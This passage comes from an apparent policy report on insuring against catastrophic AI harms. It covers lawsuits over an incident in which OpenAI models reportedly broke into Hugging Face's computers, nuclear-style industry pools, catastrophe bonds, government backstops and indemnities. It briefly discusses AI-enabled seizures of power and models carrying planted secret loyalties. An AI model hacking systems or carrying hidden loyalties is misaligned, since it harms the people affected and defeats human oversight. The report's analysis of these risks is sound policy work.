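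State governments have begun to test existing law. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT's safety. According to PPC Land (2026), the claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (an activity that unreasonably endangers or interferes with the public).

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the July incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face's computers. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and of creating a public nuisance by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards. The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's business and make the company give up any profits from these practices. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory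 has identified, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards.

Of these lawsuits, California's comes closest to Weil's idea, because the state's concern extends beyond one break-in to the danger that similar models pose to critical infrastructure. A state can also sue on behalf of the public, including people who have not yet suffered a loss. But California seeks a payment based on OpenAI's profits, whereas Weil would base damages on how much harm the models might have done.

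If California wins its lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's insurers could be less likely to pay. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). If a court agreed, the insurers could argue, as Meta's insurers did, that a foreseeable result of deliberate business decisions is not an accident.

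## Industry pools, mutual insurers and catastrophe bonds

If a developer cannot pay for a catastrophe, a law could make its rivals pay part of the bill. Owners of American nuclear reactors are already subject to such a law, and most plans for insuring catastrophic AI losses borrow from it.

### How reactor owners share a loss

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the owner of a nuclear power plant can owe the public after an accident and sets in advance who will pay. The table gives the current amounts from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

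| Layer | Who pays | How much |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers, under a policy that the owner buys for each site | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in all |
| Surcharge | The same owners, if a court finds that claims may exceed the first two layers | Up to 5 per cent more, or about $7.9 million per reactor |
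| Beyond that | Congress has to consider whether to provide more | No fixed amount |

Reactor owners pay for the second layer through retrospective premiums, which they owe only after a large loss. The law divides the bill equally among all large reactors, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). After a $10 billion accident, insurers would pay the first $500 million and owners would pay the other $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor. A company with 20 reactors would owe $2 billion even if the accident happened at a competitor's plant. The company that had the accident would pay the same amount per reactor as the others, though it would also have lost a reactor.

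Claims from the worst accident at an American nuclear power plant, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, never reached the second layer of insurance. Insurers paid about $71 million of the $140 million then available in the first. They had money ready by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, and they advanced living expenses to evacuees long before the last lawsuit ended in 2003.

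The scheme also covers some deliberate harm. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission includes theft and sabotage among the possible causes of a claim, so the public would still be compensated for damage caused by a saboteur. But the Act excludes acts of war.

Other countries cover nuclear accidents without the payments from rival operators. Under the Paris Convention, a European treaty on nuclear liability, governments provide the layers of cover above private insurance. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) gives the minimum amounts as €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together. Reactor owners under that system have less financial reason to care how well their competitors run their plants.

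### Why reactor owners accept inspections

American reactor owners also belong to organisations that inspect them. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, covers damage to their plants and the income they lose while a plant is shut. A separate pool, American Nuclear Insurers, covers claims from the public.

The rating agency AM Best reported in 2022 that NEIL has nuclear engineers on staff and on contract who help members prevent losses. After a very bad year, NEIL can charge each member ten times its annual premium, although it had never done so. To make sure members can pay, it requires them to have a good credit rating or put up collateral.

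NEIL's members must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), as Trout notes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). The industry created INPO after Three Mile Island to inspect plants and set standards stricter than the government's. Its teams include engineers on loan from other power companies. NEIL's staff read the inspection reports at INPO's office, looking for anything that could affect whether a plant is insurable, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

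Owners put up with this partly because federal rules require at least $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up each site after an accident, and only NEIL sells it. A company that INPO suspended would have trouble getting insurance, though by 2007 INPO had never needed to suspend one.

Reactor owners also share a reputation. After Three Mile Island, the head of Detroit Edison told other chief executives that each reactor owner was "a hostage of every other licensee", a remark that Taylor and Wolak quote in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (2012). Electricity has other sources, so one disaster could lead the public to close every reactor. INPO also uses the chief executives' pride. At a yearly meeting, its president showed them every company's safety score, from one to five, a practice one of them called "management by embarrassment".

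INPO has helped to remove managers who ignored it. In the 1980s it repeatedly found that Philadelphia Electric was not enforcing proper standards at its Peach Bottom plant. INPO's president wrote a stern letter to the chief executive, and an industry panel harshly criticised the senior managers. The board then pushed them into early retirement. The government had also put pressure on the company by shutting the plant in 1987 after finding operators asleep on duty.

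In the early 1980s, faults triggered automatic shutdowns at a typical American reactor about six times a year, but by 2007 most reactors had none. INPO probably deserves some of the credit. But Taylor and Wolak also point to mergers that put plants under more experienced operators, and to new pricing rules that rewarded owners for keeping reactors running. INPO's inspections failed to prevent the severe corrosion found in 2002 on a reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

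### Proposals for an AI pool

In 2024 Trout proposed a similar system for "critical AI occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Frontier AI developers would be strictly liable for these events. Their liability would also be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer, not, for example, the cloud company that ran the model. Insurers could then commit all the money they have available for such an event to one company's policy.

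Trout would cap the developer's liability well above what it could pay by itself, and make insurance compulsory. Trout thinks raising the cap far beyond $200 billion would reduce AI development without making it more careful.

Exclusive liability might work badly when a customer misuses a model. If a ministry used a model to track its critics, the critics might be able to sue only the developer. The developer could usually try to recover the damages from the ministry, but that would be hard if the ministry had sovereign immunity.

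Trout's more detailed 2025 proposal would require only the few most advanced developers to buy the insurance, for a short list of catastrophes and with coverage limits of about $2 billion or more. They could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive would do little to restrain its owner.

Insurers suggested to Trout that a few of them might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover for 6 to 10 per cent of that amount a year, but that much more than $500 million would probably be unavailable. By comparison, the owner of a single reactor pays about 0.2 per cent a year for the first layer of nuclear cover. Trout therefore wants developers to form a mutual, which would return any surplus to its members. If they refused, the government could force insurance companies into a pool that would charge more.

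*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which Trout wrote with insurers and AI researchers, proposes combining an AI mutual with catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and a government backstop. The plan does not rely on traditional insurers for most of the money, and the paper gives no firm figures for how much each layer should pay.

Benjamin Gil Friedman proposed a more direct way to involve rivals in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025). If a catastrophe would bankrupt the company that caused it, the rest of the industry would owe the victims whatever that company could not pay. Because this duty would come from the law rather than an insurance policy, the rule against insuring wilful acts would not necessarily stop victims from collecting after a chief executive's plot.

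### Who would pay for a $100 billion loss

Suppose five developers are each worth $50 billion and each have a $2 billion liability policy, and one of them causes a $100 billion loss. The table compares four arrangements. The second caps each company's share, much as Price-Anderson caps each reactor's. The third copies NEIL's right to charge ten times the annual premium, which is $200 million here, and leaves the company at fault liable for the rest.

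| Arrangement | Its policy pays | The company at fault pays | Each of the other four pays | Victims go without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pool | $2 billion | $50 billion | Nothing | $48 billion |
| Equal shares, capped at $10 billion | $2 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $48 billion |
| Mutual that can charge ten times the premium | $2 billion | $50 billion | $2 billion | $40 billion |
| Residual liability with no cap | $2 billion | $50 billion | $12 billion | Nothing |

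With a $10 billion cap, the victims receive no more than they would without a pool. The other companies pay $40 billion that the company at fault would otherwise have paid, which gives every company less reason to be careful. The cap would have to be $19.6 billion for the victims to be paid in full. Congress accepted a cap on nuclear liability because it wanted private companies to build reactors, but AI companies are already building models without a liability cap.

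Residual liability pays the victims in full, assuming the other companies keep their value. A disaster on this scale would probably frighten investors away from every developer. If it halved each developer's value to $25 billion, the company at fault could pay only that much. The other four would then owe about $18 billion each, almost three-quarters of their remaining value.

Collecting the money in advance would avoid this problem but take far too long. Five members paying $200 million a year each would need a century to save $100 billion, ignoring interest. A mutual that sold the $2 billion policies Trout has in mind would cover only 2 per cent of the loss, so it would be useful mainly for its inspections.

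### Whether rivals would catch a plot

Residual liability would give developers a reason to pay for inspections of one another. Suppose that inspecting one company costs $100 million a year and cuts its annual chance of causing the $100 billion loss from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Each of the other four saves 0.5 per cent of $12 billion, or $60 million a year on average. None of them would pay for the inspection alone, but if they split the cost, each would spend $25 million a year to save $60 million. A mutual could collect the money and send the inspectors.

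This calculation does not apply to a successful seizure of power, because the new rulers could cancel the debt. The rivals would still have good reason to look for a plot, since a competitor that controlled the state could shut them down.

However, reactor owners are easier to pool than AI developers. Even so, American Nuclear Insurers complained to Congress in 2002 of "a very small spread of risk". The nuclear scheme has 95 reactors, so a pool of five AI developers would spread the risk far less, and a single catastrophe could ruin it.

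AI developers may also care less about their rivals' failures than nuclear operators do. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would hurt the whole industry. But Taylor and Wolak observe that banks never developed the nuclear industry's fear of one another's mistakes, because the public regards finance as essential and would not shut it down. AI is becoming essential in the same way. A developer might even gain customers from a rival's failure, unlike a power company with its own territory.

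Trade secrets are another obstacle. INPO's members promise not to use what they learn for commercial advantage, and for many years most of them sold electricity at prices set by regulators, so they had little to gain from breaking that promise. Trout suggests that AI companies could lend engineers to a mutual as INPO's members do. But an engineer who inspected a rival's training code might learn methods worth billions of dollars and would still know them after returning to their own company. A mutual could hire permanent inspectors instead, but most people with the right skills already work for the AI companies.

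Antitrust law would limit what the mutual could do with its findings, because it generally forbids competitors from jointly shutting out a rival. If insurance were compulsory, a mutual that refused to cover one developer could stop it from training new models, and the developer might sue the other members for an illegal boycott. A legislature could exempt safety inspections, or require a public regulator to approve any refusal.

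A pool would be especially hard to run if one company became much larger than the rest. Suppose one developer did 80 per cent of the industry's business. If votes in the mutual were allocated by premium, and premiums rose with size, that developer would control the body meant to inspect it. If each member had one vote, its smaller competitors could outvote it and use safety rules to slow it down. The developer might also leave if it were rich enough to do without the pool and the law didn't require it to stay.

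Finally, the nuclear industry's inspectors work for the people who run it. INPO's board consists of power company chief executives, who "expect us to be demanding", Jeff Place of INPO says in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). This arrangement is reasonable when the danger is a badly run reactor. But if AI companies used it to guard against a chief executive's plot, the board would consist of possible suspects, some of whom might be working together.

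INPO also keeps its reports confidential. It used to send them to the whole industry, but that led its inspectors to soften their criticisms, so it now sends each report only to the company concerned, including its chief executive. An AI mutual would need to send findings about a chief executive's access to unreleased models to independent directors and perhaps to a regulator. INPO has occasionally done something similar. According to Trout, it once told a company's board and the government about warnings that had been ignored, and the chief executive lost his job.

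### How a catastrophe bond works

Members of an AI pool could all lose money on the same day, so some proposals would raise money from outside the industry. AI Frontiers suggests that developers sell catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use to pass hurricane and earthquake losses to investors.

Suppose a developer, known as the sponsor, wants $500 million of cover. It sets up a separate company to sell bonds for that amount, mostly to hedge funds and other large investors. The new company holds their money as collateral in safe assets that are easy to sell. The sponsor pays the investors a yearly coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If no disaster meets the conditions in the contract, known as the trigger, before the bond expires, the investors get their $500 million back. If one does, some or all of the collateral pays for the losses.

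AI Frontiers assumes that investors would lose an average of 2 per cent of their money a year. Because nobody knows the real risk, it expects them to demand a further four to six times that amount:

coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

At 12 per cent, the developer would pay $60 million a year for protection against an average loss of $10 million. Investors in hurricane bonds accept lower rates, partly because hurricanes seldom affect their other investments, but an AI disaster would probably bring down technology shares. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against those shares.

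If five developers each spent $10 million a year on catastrophe bond coupons, they could support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. The market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, according to AI Frontiers. Even $5 billion would cover just 5 per cent of a $100 billion loss, but the money would already be set aside, whereas a pool would have to collect it from companies in trouble.

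To reward safety, the coupon could also depend on how independent assessors score each developer on a "Catastrophic Risk Index", with worse scores meaning higher payments. The score would affect someone plotting misuse only if it covered the company's controls on its own leaders as well as its models' test results.

AI Frontiers argues that a bond nobody wanted to buy would be a useful warning, because the danger might be greater than developers or regulators had assumed. It could equally mean that investors did not understand the bond. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* takes this more sceptical view, because AI companies know far more about their models than investors do. It notes that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 per cent of cyber cover and concludes that they cannot replace audits and underwriting.

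### Who would decide that someone had abused power

AI Frontiers describes three kinds of trigger. Each has a particular weakness if the loss is a seizure of power.

| Trigger | Usual drawback | Added problem after a seizure of power |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages | Victims wait years | The new regime may control the court |
| A measurable event occurs | The event may not match the actual loss | The regime may control the measurements |
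| Total losses across the industry pass a threshold | Careful companies share the cost of careless ones | Loss of self-government does not appear in the total |

It also suggests a combination in which a measurable event would move the money into a holding account and a court would later release it. After a coup, the account could stay locked for as long as the regime lasted, unless the contract named a foreign court.

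Triggers are hard to write, even for experts with good data. In 2017 the World Bank issued bonds to pay for the response to pandemics. An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds paid nothing because too few people died in a second country. They paid about $196 million for COVID-19, but only in the spring of 2020, after the virus had spread around the world.

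A trigger for an AI-enabled seizure of power would depend on whether someone had seized power and whether AI had made it possible. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" even in ordinary insurance. After a coup, the evidence would be in logs that the plotters controlled. A bond could avoid disputes over AI's role by paying after any seizure of power, with or without AI, but investors would charge more for the extra risk.

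A foreign government or international organisation could certify that a seizure of power had taken place, but might have political reasons to say nothing. When Egypt's army removed the elected president in July 2013, the African Union suspended Egypt within days. The United States declined to say whether it was a coup, because American law would then have required it to cut off aid. A bond covering such seizures would have paid out only if it relied on the African Union rather than the United States.

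A panel of judges and scholars from several countries might be more reliable. The contract could list specific events for them to look for, such as the cancellation of a national election or the forced closure of the legislature. A careful ruler could avoid these events by keeping the legislature open and rigging the election. Abuse of power that builds up slowly would be harder still to cover. Research institutes publish yearly scores of how democratic each country is, but a bond that paid when the score fell below a threshold might pay out because the experts changed their opinions, or only years after the damage began.

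The collateral would also have to be out of the regime's reach. American government debt would be a poor choice for a bond that pays out when somebody seizes the American government, even though investors usually regard that debt as safe.

### Whether insiders could profit

A bond that pays after a seizure of power would tempt people to cause one, a problem that hurricane bonds don't have because nobody can cause a hurricane. In 2017 a similar incentive led a man to bomb the team bus of the German football club Borussia Dortmund after he bought options that would pay him if the club's shares fell. A court sentenced him to 14 years in prison, but some of the people tempted to seize power for a payout would be powerful enough to avoid punishment.

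The bond's sponsor might itself be behind the misuse. If a developer's chief executive led the plot, for example, the bond might pay off the developer's own debts to its victims. The contract could reduce this danger by paying victims through an independent trustee abroad and giving the company nothing.

An insider could also profit by short-selling the bonds. A member of the plot who borrowed and sold $20 million worth, then bought them back for almost nothing after the trigger, would gain close to $20 million. Betting against technology shares, which people can already do without catastrophe bonds, could bring in much more because that market is far larger. Such sums would mean little to someone who expected to rule a country, but they might persuade a hesitant engineer or officer to help.

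The people who certify the trigger would face temptations too. Their decision could move $500 million from investors to victims, so investors would have a reason to bribe or sue them. The contract could forbid them to trade in anything connected with the bond, require several of them to agree, and keep their names secret until they had decided. Secrecy would make bribery harder, but it would also make conflicts of interest harder for outsiders to spot.

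Insider trading might at least give some warning. If investors heard rumours and a bond with a year left fell from $100 to $80, the new price would imply roughly a 20 per cent chance of a total loss, ignoring interest. But the price of a little-traded bond can fall for many other reasons. A rich plotter could also hide the warning by buying bonds to keep the price up, which might not cost much with only $500 million of them outstanding.

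## Governments as insurers of last resort

Industry pools and catastrophe bonds might raise a few billion dollars after an AI catastrophe. A government could raise far more by borrowing after the disaster and repaying the debt from taxes over several decades. A $100 billion payment would come to about $750 per American household.

There are also limits to what governments can insure. A seizure of power could scare off the lenders they rely on, and Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that no government could compensate for an existential catastrophe.

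### How an expected rescue weakens care

Governments often pay for disasters even when they have not promised to. Eleven days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush signed a law that gave airlines cash and loan guarantees and created a fund for victims, which eventually paid about $7 billion. The same law capped the airlines' liability at the amount of their insurance. Families who accepted money from the fund generally gave up the right to sue the airlines.

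Trout argues that no government can credibly promise to withhold this kind of help from a critical industry or from the victims of a major disaster. A developer that expects help has less reason to be careful. Suppose it has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a $20 billion loss, which it could afford, and spending $120 million a year on security would halve that chance. The security would reduce its expected losses by $200 million a year. If the developer thinks there is an even chance that the government would cover the loss, that saving falls to $100 million, which is less than the security costs, so it no longer buys it.

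This is moral hazard without an insurance contract, so the developer pays no premium, has no deductible and undergoes no inspections. A government could preserve the developer's incentive to prevent harm by paying the victims and then recovering the money from the developer, but only if the developer had the money. Trout would instead charge developers in advance.

### The American terrorism programme

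Before September 2001, American insurers covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them about $60 billion in today's money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026). Reinsurers then largely stopped covering terrorism because they could not price it. Insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude it, and most regulators agreed (Webel, *Terrorism Risk Insurance*, 2022). AI exclusions are now spreading in much the same way, though no disaster has prompted them.

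Congress responded with the *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*. It requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover on much the same terms as their other cover, but businesses need not buy it. In return, the government shares the largest losses without charging a premium.

After an attack, insurers pay their customers first. They can claim money back from the government only if the Treasury Secretary, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, certifies the attack as terrorism. An attack that causes $5 million or less in insured losses does not qualify. Under the current terms, listed in the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), the government pays nothing unless certified attacks cost insurers more than $200 million in a year. Each insurer bears a deductible equal to 20 per cent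 of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance in the programme, and the government pays 80 per cent of its losses above that.

The sharing stops once insured losses reach $100 billion. Insurers that have met their deductibles owe nothing beyond that point, and Congress has to decide whether anyone will pay the rest.

The Treasury later recovers some of its money through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies. It must collect 140 per cent of the difference between a set amount and the losses that insurers bore themselves. For 2025 the set amount was the smaller of $53.3 billion and the total insured loss. The table applies these rules to two attacks, with invented deductibles.

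| | $30 billion attack | $100 billion attack |
|---|---|---|
| Deductibles of the insurers affected | $10 billion | $40 billion |
| The government pays | $16 billion | $48 billion |
| Insurers pay, including deductibles | $14 billion | $52 billion |
| The Treasury must recover | $22.4 billion | About $1.8 billion |

Businesses would therefore repay more than the government contributed after the smaller attack, but taxpayers might bear nearly all of its contribution after the larger one. The Treasury may choose to recover more through a surcharge of up to 3 per cent of premiums.

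The programme has never paid a claim because the Treasury has never certified an attack. Insured losses from the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing did not reach $5 million. Insurers collected $73.2 billion in terrorism premiums between 2003 and 2025.

Congress intended the US federal terrorism insurance programme to last three years. In 2005 the Treasury warned that renewing it unchanged would crowd out private insurance (Insurance Journal, 2005). Congress has since renewed it four times, though it has made insurers bear more of the losses. The programme has lapsed only once, for 12 days at the start of 2015. It was due to expire at the end of 2027, but on 8 December 2026 Congress sent President Trump a bill extending it to 2034 (Hemenway, 2026, *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*).

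An attack on the electricity network by people plotting to seize power might qualify for the US government's terrorism insurance programme. The law covers dangerous acts meant to coerce the public or the government, and since 2007 it has included attacks with no foreign backing. But the government reimburses insurers only for losses that their policies cover, so it would pay nothing if those policies excluded everything involving AI. The programme also leaves out home, life and health insurance. A plot that took over the government without damaging anything would probably produce no claims.

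### Planning for an AI catastrophe

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want the government to create an AI version of the programme's yearly exercise, in which the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers to estimate what they and the government would have to pay. All but the smallest insurers have to reply. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion, well over twice the programme's cap.

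Scenarios let insurers estimate the cost of something that has never happened, and the terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that the Treasury include AI catastrophes in its scenarios. Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI disaster might spread much further than a terrorist attack and set off other disasters, which would make it harder to describe in a few pages.

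However, the exercise covers what an attack would cost but not how likely it is, and an insurer needs both to set a premium. A scenario about a seizure of power would also require Treasury officials to imagine their own superiors as the attackers, so they might prefer to write about terrorists.

CSIS made four broader proposals in September 2026. The government would collect anonymous reports of AI incidents, as NASA does for near misses in aviation, and would require companies to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. State insurance regulators would recommend how broad AI exclusions should be and set a deadline for insurers to declare which policies cover AI. Governments would license independent bodies to inspect AI systems. Fathom, the non-profit that developed this model of inspection, paid for the CSIS research.

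Weil objects that developers who choose and pay their own inspectors could shop for lenient ones, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the inspectors would need a public licence and that state bills would bar them from owning shares in the companies they inspect. Those rules would help, although an inspector could still lose a customer by being strict.

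The last proposal is a layered government backstop, like the nuclear scheme. CSIS cites a sketch in which private insurers or developers would bear the first $500 million or so of losses, an industry pool would bear the next few tens of billions, and the government would pay above that. Congress would prepare the backstop now but wait for better data on incidents before settling its terms. It would define in advance which model failures qualify, how large the losses must be and who certifies the event.

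Even simple thresholds can cause disputes. In 2020 GAO, Congress's audit office, found that some insurers were counting losses borne by their customers towards the terrorism programme's trigger and cap, while the Treasury was not. Deliberate misuse of AI would be even harder to define, because a model that obeys a corrupt chief executive has not failed in the usual sense.

CSIS says the backstop would cost nothing if private insurers never needed it. That is true only if the promise of a backstop does not make developers less careful.

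### Trout's indemnity scheme

Trout would bypass private insurers. Developers would have to pay the government a fee for each training run that used more than a set amount of computing power. In return, the government would cover what they owed for disasters too large to insure. Trout prefers this to Weil's punitive damages because developers would know the fee in advance. The threat of an unpredictable lawsuit might lead them to spend money on lawyers instead of safety.

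A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and experts would estimate how likely it was in a yearly survey. If they put the chance that a training run would lead to a $1 trillion disaster at 0.1 per cent, the fee for that risk would be $1 billion. The experts would include the developers, since they know the most about their models.

Trout suggests basing the fee on computing power, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. This approach has a weakness that Trout identifies in the fees once charged for indemnifying American reactors. Those fees depended on a plant's maximum power, so running the plant more safely did not lower them. Likewise, two developers that used the same computing power would pay the same fee, even if only one let its chief executive use models without safeguards. To reward good controls, the survey would have to cover individual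 companies.

### Paying experts for honest answers

Nobody can check an expert's estimate against a catastrophe that may never happen. Trout therefore proposes the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Drazen Prelec of MIT published in 2004. Each expert chooses an answer and also predicts what share of the other experts will choose each answer. An expert who chose answer k receives a score of

ln(x̄ₖ ÷ ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ ÷ x̄ⱼ)

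Here x̄ₖ is the share of experts who chose answer k, and ȳₖ is the geometric average of the shares that experts predicted for it. The first term is positive if the answer is more common than people predicted. The second term measures, across all possible answers j, how far the expert's own prediction yⱼ was from the true share. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise, and α sets its weight.

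Suppose the survey asks 100 experts whether the yearly chance of a certain disaster is above 1 per cent. Forty say yes and predict that 35 per cent of experts will agree with them. Sixty say no and predict that only 20 per cent will say yes. With α set to 1, they score as follows:

| Answer | Share who chose it | Average predicted share | Score for the answer | Score for the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
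| Yes | 40% | 25% | +0.47 | −0.01 |
| No | 60% | 74% | −0.20 | −0.10 |

Experts have a reason to answer honestly because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Experts who believe the answer is yes expect 35 per cent to say yes, which is more than the average prediction. If they were right, saying yes would score about +0.36 and saying no about −0.13. Experts who believe the answer is no expect 20 per cent to say yes. If they were right, saying no would score +0.04 and saying yes −0.11. Both groups therefore expect to score higher by telling the truth, even though one of them turns out to have predicted badly.

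The method rewards sincere answers, which may still be wrong. It also works only if each expert thinks most of the others are being honest.

### Whether a developer's employees would tell the truth

Employees of a developer have a reason to lie, because a lower estimate means a lower fee for their employer. Suppose four employees could cut the fee by $20 million, or $5 million each, by saying no when they believed yes. Each would expect to lose about 0.5 points by lying, so if they cared as much about the company's money as their own, a point would have to be worth more than $10 million to deter them. With α at 1, the scores add up to zero, so the experts who said no in the example would each owe about $3 million. Few independent academics would agree to take part on those terms, and covering their losses would be expensive for the government.

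Trout's other solution is to ignore a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. The developer then gains nothing by understating the risk, but it can raise its rivals' fees by overstating it. Trout regards this incentive as useful because it would make it hard for developers to sustain a secret agreement to understate the risk. But overstating the risk is also dishonest, so the scheme depends mainly on Trout's further condition that the vast majority of the experts have no connection with developers.

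Trout would also fine developers for collusion, reward whistleblowers and ban private surveys of the experts shortly before the official one. Employees might have other reasons to give low estimates. Many own shares in their company, and a court could later use a high estimate as evidence that the company had foreseen a disaster. Keeping individual answers confidential would reduce this legal risk.

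The method is particularly unsuited to uncovering a plot, because it pays for opinions that turn out to be surprisingly common and very few people know about a plot. An engineer who found a hidden loyalty in a model would have no reason to expect other experts to know about it, and so no reason to expect a reward for reporting a high risk. The plotters would lie whatever the payment. The survey could still show that experts generally considered such a plot likely, but that would raise every developer's fee without identifying the guilty one.

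### Sharing the cost of safety research

Trout would spend the fees on AI programmes that benefit the public, including research that helps developers reduce their risks. Developers tend to underfund such research because their competitors benefit from the results too. Trout's remedy is quadratic financing, which Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl described in 2019. Developers contribute to the projects they find useful, and the government tops up each project until its total funding F is

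F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where c₁ to cₙ are the contributions from n developers. If five developers each give $1 million, the project receives $25 million, of which the government provides $20 million. If one developer gives $5 million and the others give nothing, the project receives $5 million and the government adds nothing. Broad support therefore attracts more public money than a single large donation.

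When five developers give equal amounts, an extra dollar from any one of them adds about $5 to the project. Each keeps giving until another dollar of research is worth only 20 cents to it. The five together then value that dollar at exactly $1, so the amount of funding is efficient if nobody else benefits. The public would also benefit from safer models, so even this amount could be too little.

A developer could cheat by dividing $5 million among five subsidiaries, which would attract $20 million of public money for its favourite project. Trout recommends safeguards against this kind of fraud and against developers agreeing to fund one another's projects. Letting developers choose which research to fund could also be a problem when the danger comes from their own leaders. A chief executive might fund research on preventing accidents but ignore research on preventing executives from misusing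 a model.

Money spent on research would not be available for victims, so the government would still have to tax or borrow after a disaster. Trout would give the scheme an expiry date, but the terrorism programme's history suggests that Congress might keep renewing it.

### Indemnities for military suppliers

The American government already indemnifies some companies whose work for the military is too dangerous to insure, but the companies need a written promise. In 1984, manufacturers of the herbicide Agent Orange agreed to pay $180 million to settle veterans' claims. Two of them sought reimbursement from the government, but the Supreme Court rejected their claim in 1996 because their contracts contained no indemnity.

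Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, allows the US government to indemnify contractors when this would help national defence. Under the standard contract clause, the government pays claims by outsiders for death, injury and property damage, and also covers damage to the contractor's own property. The loss must result from a risk that the contract defines as unusually hazardous or nuclear, and the indemnity covers only what insurance does not. Only the head of the agency can approve it.

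The clause does not treat wilful misconduct the way an insurance policy does. If one of the contractor's senior managers causes the loss deliberately or in bad faith, the contractor loses cover for its own property and for most claims by the government, but the government still pays claims by outsiders.

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company planted a secret loyalty in the software for military drones, which then killed civilians. If the contract had defined this risk, the government would pay the damages the company owed the victims' families, whereas an ordinary liability insurer would probably refuse to pay. The government's payment would help the families, but it would also spare the company's shareholders what might be the largest bill for the crime. They would then have less reason to supervise the chief executive.

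The indemnity helps victims only if the company owes them something. If the company could use the defence for government-specified designs, there would be nothing to indemnify. The losses of people whom the military had tracked unlawfully might also not count as injury or property damage.

An indemnified developer might ask fewer questions about how the military used its model. The defence secretary who approved the indemnity could be the official who ordered the model's misuse.

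### When the government is the suspected wrongdoer

A government that insured people against its own abuse of AI would decide whether the abuse had occurred, hold the money and rule on the claims. The US government already has much of this power under its terrorism insurance programme. The Treasury Secretary, whom the President can dismiss, decides whether an attack counts as terrorism, and the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 bars courts from reviewing that decision.

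A separate American fund compensates people with court judgments against states that sponsor terrorism. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, an official appointed by the Attorney General decides the claims, usually with no appeal to a judge. When claimants sued for larger payments, the same court ruled that Congress had left it no power to hear their case. Such rules save time when the wrongdoer is a foreign state, but if the wrongdoer were the President, they would let the President's appointees block every payment.

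Governments sometimes compensate people they have wronged, but it can take decades. During the Second World War the United States imprisoned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, and in 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the order removing them from their homes. Congress apologised in 1988 and awarded each survivor $20,000, but many of the victims had died by then.

Where courts remain independent, victims can be compensated without waiting for politicians to agree. Since 1956 the American government has had a permanent fund for paying court judgments against it, so Congress does not have to vote on each one. A scheme for AI abuse could use the same fund and allow judges to review every decision. Certification could be the job of the Comptroller General, who runs the Government Accountability Office, serves a 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress. But agencies usually do not have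 to repay the fund, so their officials have little financial reason to avoid lawsuits.

A government compensation fund would not survive a successful seizure of power, since the new regime could empty it. Taxpayers would also be paying for harm done to taxpayers. Payouts could move money from people who lost little to people who lost a lot, but they could not make the country as a whole better off.

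### Putting the money out of the government's reach

A government could send money abroad while it was still democratic, so that a later regime could not take it. The government would have to give up ownership of the money, because otherwise a new regime that foreign courts recognised as lawful could claim it. A legislature might be reluctant to part with $10 billion for an event it considered unlikely, and that sum would cover only a tenth of a $100 billion loss.

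Independent trustees could then decide who received the money. A partial precedent is the handling of the Afghan central bank's reserves, which the United States froze after the Taliban seized power in 2021. In 2022 it moved $3.5 billion of them to a foundation in Switzerland, whose trustees included two Afghan economists as well as American and Swiss officials. This kept the money from the Taliban, but three years later the foundation had paid out nothing for the benefit of Afghans. Trustees of a fund covering AI misuse would need firm rules on when to pay and an outside court that could enforce them.

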